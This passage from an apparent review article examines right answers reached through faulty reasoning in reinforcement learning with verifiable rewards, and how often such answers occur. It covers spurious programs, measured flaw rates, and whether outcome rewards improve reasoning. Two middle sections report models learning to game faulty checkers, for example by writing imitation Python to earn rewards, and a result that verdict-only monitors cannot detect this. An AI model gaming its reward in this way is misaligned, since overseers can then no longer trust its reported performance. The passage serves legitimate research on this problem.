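
Researchers ran into this feedback loop years before RLVR, in semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a program. They often had the correct result for each sentence but not the correct program, so they rewarded any program that gave that result. They called programs that did so by accident "spurious". *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016) gives the example of a program that looks up where a person was born when the question asks where the person died. It gets the right answer for anyone who died in their birthplace.

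Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, studied instructions for moving people, such as one that sends a man with a yellow hat to the left of a woman dressed in blue. One spurious program moved whoever wore a red shirt to position 1. It earned the reward because the person in the red shirt happened to be the same man, and position 1 happened to be the same place. These two substitutions are not compensating errors, since either alone would also have given the right result. On average, at least 1,600 programs earned the reward for each training example, and almost none of them captured the instruction's meaning.

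If a spurious program, one that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, is 100 times as probable as the correct program, it receives about 99 per cent of the update. Guu and colleagues described this as the rich getting richer. On one training example, a standard method gave a probability of 0.887 to a single spurious program, which identified people by their position. On new examples, the trained model referred to people only by position, never by their shirts or hats. Giving all the rewarded programs equal weight helps rare correct programs, but also rare spurious ones. It raised accuracy from 33.5 to 42.4 per cent on that task but lowered it from 34.3 to 23.5 per cent on another.

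Guu and colleagues also argued that training on many examples may favor correct programs over spurious ones. If many examples mention a yellow hat, the correct reading of "yellow hat" works in all of them, while the spurious programs differ from one example to the next, so the updates for the correct reading add up while those for the spurious programs may cancel out. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) used this idea on a task where every answer was true or false, which made lucky programs very common. Each sentence came with four different images, so a spurious program was likely to fail on at least one. A program that is right half the time by chance would pass all four only 1 time in 16.

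### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

Likewise, if the delivery charge in the delivery problem is 7 instead of 5, the correct answer is 67, but the faulty solution still gives 65. A model that trains on many such problems will usually lose the reward when it makes these two mistakes. Chance cancellations of this kind act as random errors in the reward, which do relatively little harm.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, explain why. They note that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of bad rollouts and wrongly rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of good ones, at random. The average reward for good rollouts then exceeds that for bad ones by

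$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

instead of by 1. As long as $J$ is positive, training still pushes in the right direction, though more slowly. This is closely related to the theorem by Wen and colleagues. If "good" means sound reasoning, $\rho^+$ is $\beta$ and $\rho^-$ is $1-\alpha$, so $J$ is $\alpha - \beta$. In the example with 100 rollouts, it is 0.7.

Checker errors can do more harm when they are persistent, so that the same kind of rollout is wrongly accepted again and again. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using checkers with deliberate faults. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final accuracy. When a checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation Python code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi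 report that its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with an accurate checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model still did mostly correct arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. By then almost every rollout earned the reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

A checker's overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. One checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one, and accuracy levelled off. Another accepted them on one side only, so it made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse. It mattered more how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it coincided with correct answers. A fault that worked only half the time did not become established. This is consistent with the calculation for faulty habits, because the models could learn to do the arithmetic correctly far more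 than half the time.

These checkers accepted wrong answers, whereas a flawed positive has a right one, but the same lesson applies. Compensating errors are dangerous to the extent that a model can reproduce them. Two unrelated slips that cancel on one set of numbers are hard to repeat on another, but a method that mistakenly doubles a quantity in one step and halves it in a later one works on every problem of its type. Errors can also be tied to particular tasks, as in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which ran a trial with an existing set of programming tests that wrongly passed some programs.

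### When reward rises and sound reasoning declines

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out exactly when training raises the reward while making correct responses rarer. They study incorrect responses that pass an imperfect checker. The same mathematics applies if "correct" means a sound solution with a right answer and the incorrect responses that pass are flawed positives.

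Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout earns the reward, and let $q$ be the flawed share of the rewarded rollouts. The probability of a sound, rewarded solution is then $p(1-q)$. Writing $\dot p$ and $\dot q$ for the rates at which $p$ and $q$ change, this probability changes at the rate

$$(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q.$$

The share of sound solutions therefore falls whenever $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$, that is, when the growing flawed share reduces it more than the rising reward increases it. In the softmax example where flawed positives start ahead, sound solutions increase from 14 to 18 per cent of rollouts as the reward rises from 41 to 90 per cent, then fall to 9 per cent as the reward reaches 99 per cent. Moya and colleagues saw the same pattern in a slightly more complex simulation. When errors made up 10 per cent of accepted responses at the start, correctness improved. At 30 per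 cent, it improved and then declined, and at 50 per cent it declined throughout.

A language model's parameters affect many outputs at once, so the commoner kind need not always win. For each kind of rollout, let $g$ be the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that kind more likely. Moya and colleagues show that the flawed share grows exactly when

$$(g_F - g_S)\cdot(g_S - g_N) + q\,\lVert g_F - g_S\rVert^2 > 0.$$

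The last term is never negative, and for given directions it increases with the flawed share, so the effect is again self-reinforcing. The other term can be positive or negative. Suppose flawed positives consist of the same bad steps as wrong solutions and differ only in luck, so that $g_F = g_N$. The left side is then $-(1-q)\lVert g_S - g_N\rVert^2$, which is negative, and the flawed share falls because training that suppresses wrong solutions also suppresses the lucky ones. The flawed share can grow only if the model can distinguish flawed positives from wrong solutions, for example by learning which mistakes cancel each other.

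To test their analysis on a language model, Moya and colleagues gave the small model Qwen2-0.5B a task of replacing the digits in a sequence. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones wrong. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30 per cent correct responses, 30 per cent wrong responses that the checker would accept and 40 per cent that it would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's responses to new prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The researchers had designed the setting to produce this problem, with an easy error that was as common as the correct response from the start.

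The rewards would not have revealed the failure. Moya and colleagues prove that a training record would look the same whether all the accepted responses were correct or some were errors, so no monitor that relies only on the checker's verdicts can tell the two cases apart. Extra information about correctness removes this limit. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to adjust training, 95.2 per cent of the model's responses were correct. For mathematics problems, getting this information requires a person or another model to read the reasoning and judge whether each step is valid.

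## How often do models reach right answers through faulty steps?

Estimates of the share of right answers that rest on faulty steps range from 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The lowest is also one of the earliest and comes from Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 read 50 correct solutions to grade-school word problems and found one that was right by chance. Later studies used harder problems and mostly stricter standards. A rate means little unless the reader knows which problems the models attempted, what counted as an error and who judged the solutions.

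### When another model is the judge

Reading solutions is slow, so researchers often use a model to do it. Ding and colleagues gave mathematics problems from DAPO-Math, a set they also used for training, to three models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B, then checked the solutions that reached the right answer and flagged 20 to 40 per cent of them as flawed.

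The measured rate of right answers reached through faulty steps depends on how well the judge can tell flawed solutions from sound ones. When Ding and colleagues tested a range of possible judges, many were too critical. They caught most of the real flaws but also objected to trivial things such as unsimplified fractions.

Data from Mang and colleagues show how much this can distort a rate. Human annotators and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same 859 solutions with right answers. The solutions came from two versions of a small Qwen3 model, one trained with an outcome reward and one with a reward for the reasoning.

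| Problem set | Right answers | Flawed, according to annotators | Flawed, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (school competitions) | 316 | 44 (14%) | 94 (30%) |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 (41%) | 36 (51%) |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 (45%) | 122 (52%) |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) | 136 (58%) |

Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that the annotators considered flawed, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 they considered sound. About a quarter of its flags were therefore false alarms by the annotators' standard, although Mang and colleagues write that it makes "very few spurious accusations". False alarms inflate the measured rate of flawed solutions most where real flaws are rare, and on MATH500 they more than doubled it. For the version trained with an outcome reward, the annotators' rate was 38 per cent and Gemini's was 46.

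A judge with Gemini's error rates would report 20 per cent if the true rate were about 4 per cent, and 40 per cent if it were about 29 per cent. Qwen3-32B may be a better or worse judge than Gemini, so we can't use these numbers to correct the range that Ding and colleagues reported. But at the lower end of that range, most of the flagged cases could be false alarms.

### Problems chosen to provoke flaws

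Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025, this time using only human judges. They selected 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound solution. Each leading model attempted each problem once.

| Model | Right answers | Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
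| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

One of the problems asks how many pairs of positive numbers $(a, b)$ satisfy

$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b) = 32ab.$$

There is exactly one pair, $a = 1/2$ and $b = 1$. For positive numbers, $x + y$ is at least $2\sqrt{xy}$, with equality only when $x = y$. Applying this to each bracket gives a short proof that the left side is at least $32ab$, with equality only at that pair. Claude found the pair by trial, tried some others without success, and claimed that there were no more. GPT-5 ignored the possibility of a zero denominator, and o4-mini made a mistake when it changed variables.

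Stronger models still produce flawed positives, but these rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems because the researchers chose problems on which another model had made mistakes. The rate for o4-mini may also be too high, because the model often left out steps, which made its solutions hard to judge.

### When the solution has to be a proof

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard to solutions of olympiad problems by DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, both trained with outcome rewards. Three graduate students with competition experience reviewed each solution in turn, checking whether every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps without gaps.

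| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Half of the right answers therefore had flawed reasoning. For OpenMathReasoning, the paper's introduction gives the flawed share as 57.7 per cent, but in its results that figure is the share of right answers with sound reasoning (30 of 52).

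Logical fallacies and guesses made up over 90 per cent of the flaws, and they vary widely in seriousness. In one problem, all five roots of $x^5 - 10x^3 + ax^2 + bx + c$ are real, and the task is to find the largest possible root, $m$. The model assumed that the other four roots were equal and got $m = 4$, which is correct. Its solution needed only one more line to be a proof. The other four roots add up to $-m$ and their squares add up to $20 - m^2$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $m^2 \le 4(20 - m^2)$, and $m$ can't exceed 4. Another solution added 1, 5, 9 and about 6.2 and gave the total as 12. The true total is about 21, but 12 was the correct answer to the problem. Both solutions count as flawed, but only the second looks as if its steps were adjusted to fit an answer.

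Graders who allow small omissions find fewer flaws. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues collected models' solutions to 112 problems from American competitions that normally grade only the answer. People with olympiad experience then judged the solutions with right answers as proofs, following guidelines on how much a solution could leave out. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8 per cent of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30 per cent, although the two models had found similar numbers of right answers.

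When two people graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4 per cent of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this that each grader is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. If graders reject 5 per cent of valid proofs, a model whose proofs were all valid would still appear to lose 5 per cent. Grading error could therefore explain much of Gemini's 8 per cent loss, but not much of o3's 30 per cent.

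*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports results at the other extreme. Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 71.5 per cent of the problems, but only 6.0 per cent of its solutions passed when a judge also examined the steps, so more than nine in ten of its solutions with right answers failed. OpenAI's o1 fell from 62.5 to 8.0 per cent. As Dekoninck and colleagues note, the judge was built from language models, so some of the failures may be false alarms.

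Inequality problems are also unusually easy to answer without a proof. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the task is to find the largest $k$ for which an inequality holds for all allowed values of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The model tried $a = b = c = 1$, which set no limit on $k$, then $a = b = 2$ and $c = 0$, which gave $k = (\sqrt{13} - 3)/2$. It checked one more case and stopped. The answer was right because the second case happened to be the most restrictive.

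Newer models also score higher on answers than on proofs at research level. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded proofs for problems they had written, and a program checked the answers to follow-up questions. GPT-5.4, added in a later update, completed an estimated 49 per cent of the proofs and scored 75 per cent on the follow-up questions. The two scores are for different tasks, so the gap between them is not a rate of flawed positives. For example, one problem asks for a general formula for the number of certain graphs, and the follow-ups ask for three particular values. A model might compute those values without proving the formula. The grading was also less consistent than for competition problems, as two graders gave the same score on a scale from 0 to 3 only 56 per cent of the time.

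*QEDBENCH* (2026), in which experts graded university-level proofs, describes many of these failures as near misses. On analysis problems, for instance, models often earned high partial marks without producing a fully rigorous proof. Pass/fail grading would not distinguish these near misses from wild guesses.

### A count of 237 physics solutions

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined newer models and recorded the role each error played in the solution. They started with 228 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. They removed questions that had images, only required recalling a fact or were badly posed. They also removed multiple-choice questions to make lucky guesses less likely. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the remaining 79 questions in numbered steps, producing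 237 solutions.

The researchers corrected the reference answers to 14 of these questions. Wrong reference answers can distort any count of flawed positives, because sound solutions are graded as incorrect and faulty ones can be graded as correct.

For each solution, they recorded whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first to contain a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps. They did not count a missing justification or an abandoned approach as an error, but they did count a false statement made while trying that approach, even if the model later corrected it.

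Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, and GPT-5.5 challenged its labels. The lead author then combined the two sets, resolving disagreements without seeing whether the physicists or the models had proposed each label.

Of the 237 solutions, 83 had wrong answers and 154 had right ones. Among the 154, 130 had no error and 24 (16 per cent) had at least one. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 by how the error related to the answer:

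- Eight errors were in attempts that the model abandoned, or in claims that it later repaired. In a problem about quantum channels, a model wrongly gave the rank of a matrix as 1, then calculated it correctly several steps later.
- Seven were in side remarks. One question asked for the amplitude of a wave after it passed through a slab, and the model got the amplitude right but misdescribed the wave's phase.
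- Seven were numerical or algebraic errors that did not change the requested result.
- Two undermined the argument for the answer.

One of the last two concerned a mathematical model of a violin. The task was to identify which parameters change when a player fits a mute to the bridge, and whether the last parameter in that group goes up or down. That parameter was a resonance frequency, but the solution gave "down" because an amplitude would decrease. The answer was right because the mute's extra mass also lowers the frequency. With only two possible directions, reasoning about the wrong quantity can easily give the right answer.

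The other problem was to count the eigenvalues of a certain kind below 14 in a theory with extra dimensions of space, where these eigenvalues are related to the possible masses of particles. The model wrongly concluded that every nonzero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice, and then used an incorrect frequency. It counted zero and one such pair, making three. The supposed pair is actually two different values, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

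Two out of 154 is 1.3 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 5 per cent. The count of 24 is uncertain too. The physicists and the models agreed only 79 per cent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and an author had to settle the labels of 16 of the 24. The labellers also had the correct answers at hand, which Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge may have made subtle errors in right-answer solutions easier to miss. They found the same weakness when they tested models as checkers.

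### Why the rates differ so much

The definition of an error can change the rate more than tenfold, even for the same solutions. The four categories show what the rate for these physics solutions would be under narrower definitions:

| What counts as an error | Flawed solutions | Share of 154 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any false claim | 24 | 16% |
| The same, except in abandoned or repaired attempts | 16 | 10% |
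| The same, except in side remarks as well | 9 | 6% |
| Only errors that undermine the argument | 2 | 1% |

Counting missing justifications as errors would instead raise the rate. Guo and colleagues count the solution that assumed four equal roots as flawed, but Yeadon and colleagues would not count an unproved claim as an error if it was plausible and true. More than half of the flaws that Mang and colleagues sorted into types were missing justifications. The difference between 16 per cent for physics and 50 per cent for olympiad problems therefore doesn't show that newer models reason more soundly, although they may.

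Researchers also disagree about whether to count mistakes in abandoned attempts. Mang and colleagues told their automatic judge to ignore mistakes that the model later corrected, but Yeadon and colleagues counted them. In a pilot study, Yeadon and colleagues' annotators disagreed more about how to treat such attempts than about anything else. The choice matters especially for models that write out a lot of trial and error before they settle on an approach.

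The share of right answers that come from faulty solutions depends strongly on problem difficulty, even when the definition of a faulty solution stays the same. When sound solutions are rare, faulty ones can make up most of a model's right answers, as in the multiplication tests by Dziri and colleagues. Suppose sound attempts always reach the right answer and faulty ones do so 5 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the model's attempts are sound, faulty attempts produce 0.6 per cent of its right answers. That share rises to 31 per cent if 10 per cent of attempts are sound, and to 83 per cent if 1 per cent are.

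Flawed positives, or right answers reached through faulty steps, were more common on harder problems. In Mang and colleagues' comparison, the rate found by annotators rose from 14 per cent on MATH500 to 53 per cent on OlympiadBench. Ding and colleagues grouped problems by how often a model answered them correctly, and found that flawed positives were most common where it rarely succeeded. In an extreme case, none of the 13 right answers to IMO problems had sound reasoning.

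### How many are compensating errors?

None of these studies counts compensating errors separately, and few of their published examples contain any. One clear case is among the seven numerical and algebraic errors in the physics solutions. The problem concerned a theory with two parts, and the answer was a product of one factor from each. The model used the same wrong formula for both factors, which put an extra term in each. This term is always 1 or −1, so the two copies multiply to 1. If the model had made the mistake in only one factor, the answer would have had the wrong sign whenever the term was −1. As in Berkeley's tangent calculation, the errors cancel every time, so a model could learn to repeat them.

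Guo and colleagues published a less clear case. A station uses one of four passwords each week, chosen at random from the three that it did not use the week before. If it uses password A in week 1, what is the probability that it uses A in week 7? The model correctly reasoned that the probability $P_n$ for week $n$ satisfies $P_{n+1} = (1 - P_n)/3$, and applied this six times to get 61/243. It then checked the result with a general formula, which should have been

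$$P_n = \tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{9}{4}\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^n.$$

While checking its answer, the model wrote a plus sign instead of the first minus sign, then treated $(-1/3)^7$ as positive. Either mistake alone would have given 121/486, but together they gave 61/243 again. Guo and colleagues present this as a doubly flawed process that paradoxically reaches the right answer, but the model had already reached that answer through a sound derivation.

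By Yeadon and colleagues' classification, at most 8 of the 154 physics solutions with right answers (5 per cent) could involve compensating errors. This rough limit leaves out errors in abandoned attempts and side remarks, because the answer does not depend on them. Only the solution with the repeated formula is a confirmed case. The violin solution is not a case, since it made a single mistake, about which quantity to consider. The eigenvalue solution made two mistakes, but Yeadon and colleagues do not say whether either alone would have changed the count.

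## Does training on final answers make reasoning sounder or less sound?

Training on final answers usually makes sound solutions more common, but it doesn't reliably increase the share of right answers that rest on sound reasoning. The evidence comes from experiments that follow a model through training or compare models trained in different ways, since counting flawed positives at a single moment can't show what training did. Most of these experiments used small, open models, because researchers need a model's weights to train it and can seldom afford to train a large one. The largest model, used in 2022, had 70 billion parameters, the next largest had 32 billion, and several had about one billion. The results may therefore not carry over to today's leading models.

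### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison, using the 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One version learned from final answers alone. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. Another version learned to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K, which gave it an example of every step. A third imitated the human solutions first and then trained on final answers.

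The first two versions got nearly the same share of final answers wrong. Two annotators read 200 solutions with right answers from each version to measure trace error, the share of right answers with at least one incorrect step.

| Training | Wrong answers | Trace error (average) | Both annotators found an error | At least one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9% | 31.7% |
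| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6% | 19.6% |

When one annotator found an error in a solution, the other agreed only about a quarter of the time. Even so, the version trained only on final answers did worse by either standard than the one trained on human solutions.

Some of the difference may be a matter of wording. In the paper's example, which the researchers picked for being bad, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The solution correctly multiplies 3 by 2 and then by 2 days to get 12 masks, but one step reads that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

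The gap in trace error between 19.8 and 11.4 per cent could equally mean that training on final answers made the reasoning worse or that imitating human solutions made it better, because there is no trace error figure for the model before either kind of training. The only before-and-after comparison is between the last two rows, where trace error rose from 11.4 to 12.1 per cent. This is a difference of one or two solutions in 200, well within chance.

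The researchers also trained two reward models to score each step of a solution. One learned from the annotators' judgements of the steps. The other learned only from final answers, so its training data labelled every step "correct" if the answer was right and "incorrect" if it was wrong. To the researchers' surprise, the second model's scores agreed with the annotators' labels for 85 per cent of steps, and with labels based on the final answer for only 77 per cent.

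The delivery problem shows how this can happen. If a solution takes the discount as 20 but forgets the delivery charge, the answer-based labels mark its first step as incorrect. Over many solutions, however, a discount of 20 leads to the right answer more often than a discount of 15, and a reward model can learn that. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer.

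Choosing among the 96 solutions with this reward model cut the trace error of the version trained on human solutions from 11.4 to 4.4 per cent. The reward model trained on the annotators' labels did only slightly better, at 3.5 per cent. Final answers therefore carry a lot of information about the steps, at least on these problems. Uesato and colleagues warned that this may be special to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

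### More sound solutions

Wen and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that training makes sound reasoning more likely on average, also tested this experimentally. They wanted to explain a puzzling finding about Pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem reaches the right answer. RLVR raises Pass@1, but when $K$ is large, the original model often catches up with the trained one. Some researchers had concluded that RLVR teaches a model no new reasoning and only helps it find solutions it could already produce.

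Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's successes were flawed positives. They therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if the answer and the chain of thought are both correct. If $G$ rollouts on a problem include $C$ with right answers, of which $D$ also have sound reasoning, the two measures are

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}.$$

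In the earlier example of eight attempts at the delivery problem, four reached the right answer and three of those were sound. With two attempts, Pass@2 is 79 per cent and CoT-Pass@2 is 64 per cent.

The experiment compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained with RLVR. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judged each chain of thought three times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the original model caught up on Pass@K as $K$ increased, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is the stronger evidence because the exam took place after the cutoff for the original model's training data. On two easier problem sets, the advantage was less apparent. On a fifth set, which includes many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement, perhaps because its RLVR training had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number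 answers.

One of the original model's flawed solutions comes close to a textbook case of compensating errors. The problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on the hyperbola

$$\frac{x^2}{20} - \frac{y^2}{24} = 1$$

and whose diagonals cross at the origin. It asks for the greatest number that is less than the squared length of the diagonal $BD$ for all of them. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus is a square with diagonal $a$. It then placed a corner at $(a/2, a/2)$, although that point is too far from the origin for a diagonal of length $a$. Putting the point into the equation gave $a^2 = 480$, which is the correct answer. With the corner in the right place, the square would have given 960, so the second error made up for the first. The judge objected to both steps.

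If the judge passed flawed solutions too easily, this would mostly help the original model, which produced more of them, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the trained model's lead. But the judge had instructions to treat missing steps as errors and may have rejected some sound but brief solutions, so part of the lead could come from more complete writing. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions on difficult problems by hand and found it fairly reliable, though it made some mistakes.

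They also repeated the training to see when the improvement began. CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 AIME rose within the first 20 training steps. On the training problems, the share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose throughout the run, for both easy and hard problems. Progress was slow, however, and on hard problems this share rose more slowly than the share of answers that were right.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, also report an improvement, but their evidence is weaker. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K and had GPT-4o look for errors in its solutions. On problems that only the trained model solved, GPT-4o found no errors in about 85 per cent of its solutions, and the equivalent figure for the original model was zero. The original model's figure had to be zero, because the measure gives no credit for solutions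 with wrong answers. GPT-4o was also a poor judge. It labelled 57.8 per cent of a test set correctly, when always answering "no error" would have scored 50 per cent.

### A flawed share that did not fall

Ding and colleagues followed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as it trained on the same problems Wen and colleagues used. Its accuracy rose steadily, but throughout the run about 30 per cent of its right answers had flawed reasoning, as judged by Qwen3-32B.

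This is compatible with an increase in sound reasoning. Suppose accuracy rises from 20 to 60 per cent while the share of right answers reached by flawed reasoning stays at 30 per cent. Sound solutions then rise from 14 to 42 per cent of all rollouts, and right answers with flawed reasoning rise from 6 to 18 per cent. CoT-Pass@1 would triple, but a user who saw a right answer would have no more reason than before to trust the steps.

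The two runs conflict on whether the share of right answers reached by sound reasoning increases. Wen and colleagues found a slow rise, and Ding and colleagues found almost none. The runs used different judges, and their models differed in size and earlier training. False alarms by the judge would not hide a large improvement. With the error rates that Mang and colleagues measured for Gemini, a true fall of 10 percentage points in the flawed share would still appear as a fall of about 8.

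A changing mix of problems could explain more. Imagine 100 attempts at an easy problem and 100 at a hard one:

| | Easy: right (flawed) | Hard: right (flawed) | Flawed share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 50 (15) | 0 | 30% |
| Late in training | 90 (18) | 30 (18) | 30% |

The flawed share on the easy problem falls from 30 to 20 per cent, but the model has started to solve the hard problem, mostly by faulty reasoning, so the overall share stays the same. Wen and colleagues calculated the share for each problem before averaging, which gives less weight to problems with many right answers. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it fits Ding and colleagues' finding that flawed positives are most common on problems a model rarely solves.

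Ding and colleagues interpreted that finding to mean that rewarding flawed positives helps a model while it cannot yet solve a problem properly, but later keeps it from replacing its faulty methods. A second training run gave this view some support. When they penalized flawed positives from the start, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy on the AIME. The comparison between easy and hard problems is weaker support because it does not follow any one problem from a flawed solution to a sound one.

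On some problems, a model may never progress from flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer to sound reasoning. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that a model solved less than 10 per cent of the time before training. In their main experiment, with a half-billion-parameter model, 26 per cent of these problems improved in all three training runs. Another 30 per cent stayed below a 10 per cent success rate in all three, even though the model sometimes reached the right answer and got the reward. The researchers often found incoherent or wrong steps in the rewarded solutions to these problems.

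The gap between the two kinds of problem remained even when Chen and colleagues arranged the training so that every problem contributed one right answer in each group of eight, so a shortage of rewards was not the cause. They also compared how training on each problem's right answers would change the model. The changes were similar across easy problems, so learning to solve one helped with others, but the changes for problems that never improved had little in common with those for any other problem. One would expect this if the model reached the right answers to those problems by accident, in a different way for each, though Chen and colleagues suspect a deeper cause in how the model represents these problems.

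Training can also strengthen wrong steps that earn no reward. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess puzzles, where a program can check every move. The reward was 1 if the model played the whole solution correctly and 0 otherwise. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, the model learned to play correct moves it had almost never played before, but some wrong moves also became more likely. A wrong move ended the puzzle without a reward, so these increases must be side effects, perhaps of what the model learned from other positions.

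### Steps that the answer does not depend on

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) defined one measure of whether a model uses its written steps and another of whether a reader can follow those steps to the answer.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the chain of thought. The researchers cut the chain off after its first $k$ tokens and made the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it then gives the answer it originally gave, and let $T$ be the length of the full chain. CIR is the average difference between the shortened chains and the full one:

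$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If the model already gives its final answer a probability near 1 before it writes any steps, CIR is close to zero.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the steps are enough to determine the answer. The researchers deleted every mention of the answer from the chain of thought, then gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

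Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 tasks, including geometry, number puzzles and matrix operations. CIR, which measures how much the reasoning affects the final answer, fell on 19 of them. SR, which measures whether a verifier can reach an unambiguous answer from the reasoning alone, fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote the steps. In one matrix task, accuracy improved while the chains of thought shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results.

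Both measures reliably increased only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks with smaller gains, SR fell in 63 per cent of cases. A likely reason is that the model didn't need written steps for many of these tasks. When the researchers trained it to answer directly, it did about as well as when trained with written reasoning on the tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15. On the other tasks, accuracy was about 18 points higher when the model was trained with written reasoning.

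These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, because neither CIR nor SR measures whether the steps are valid. The faulty delivery solution could score well on both. Its answer of 65 may depend on the false discount, which would make CIR high. GPT-4o-mini could get 65 without the question by completing the subtraction of 15 from 80, and get 65 with the question by solving the problem properly, so SR would be 1. A model could also settle on an answer first and then write a sound solution, in which case CIR would be near zero.

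The findings limit what an outcome reward can be expected to achieve. If the answer does not depend on the steps, rewarding the answer puts little pressure on the model to improve them. The effect may be stronger on these tasks than on competition mathematics, where models usually need the written working. Yu and colleagues raised both measures by changing the training, so the decline was not inevitable.

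### Does the model get better at noticing errors?

A model might also reason more soundly because it has become better at detecting mistakes. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for such a change inside OLMo-2-1B, an open model whose developers published copies from different points in training. They used 13 copies, from step 200 to step 2,600. Between those steps, the model's first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K problems rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent.

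The researchers took solutions that the model had got right, planted an arithmetic error in an early step, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers, and had the model write the rest. For each copy, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect the planted error from the model's internal activity. On a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes' scores for errors of this kind stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, with no clear trend. Two other kinds of planted error gave similar results.

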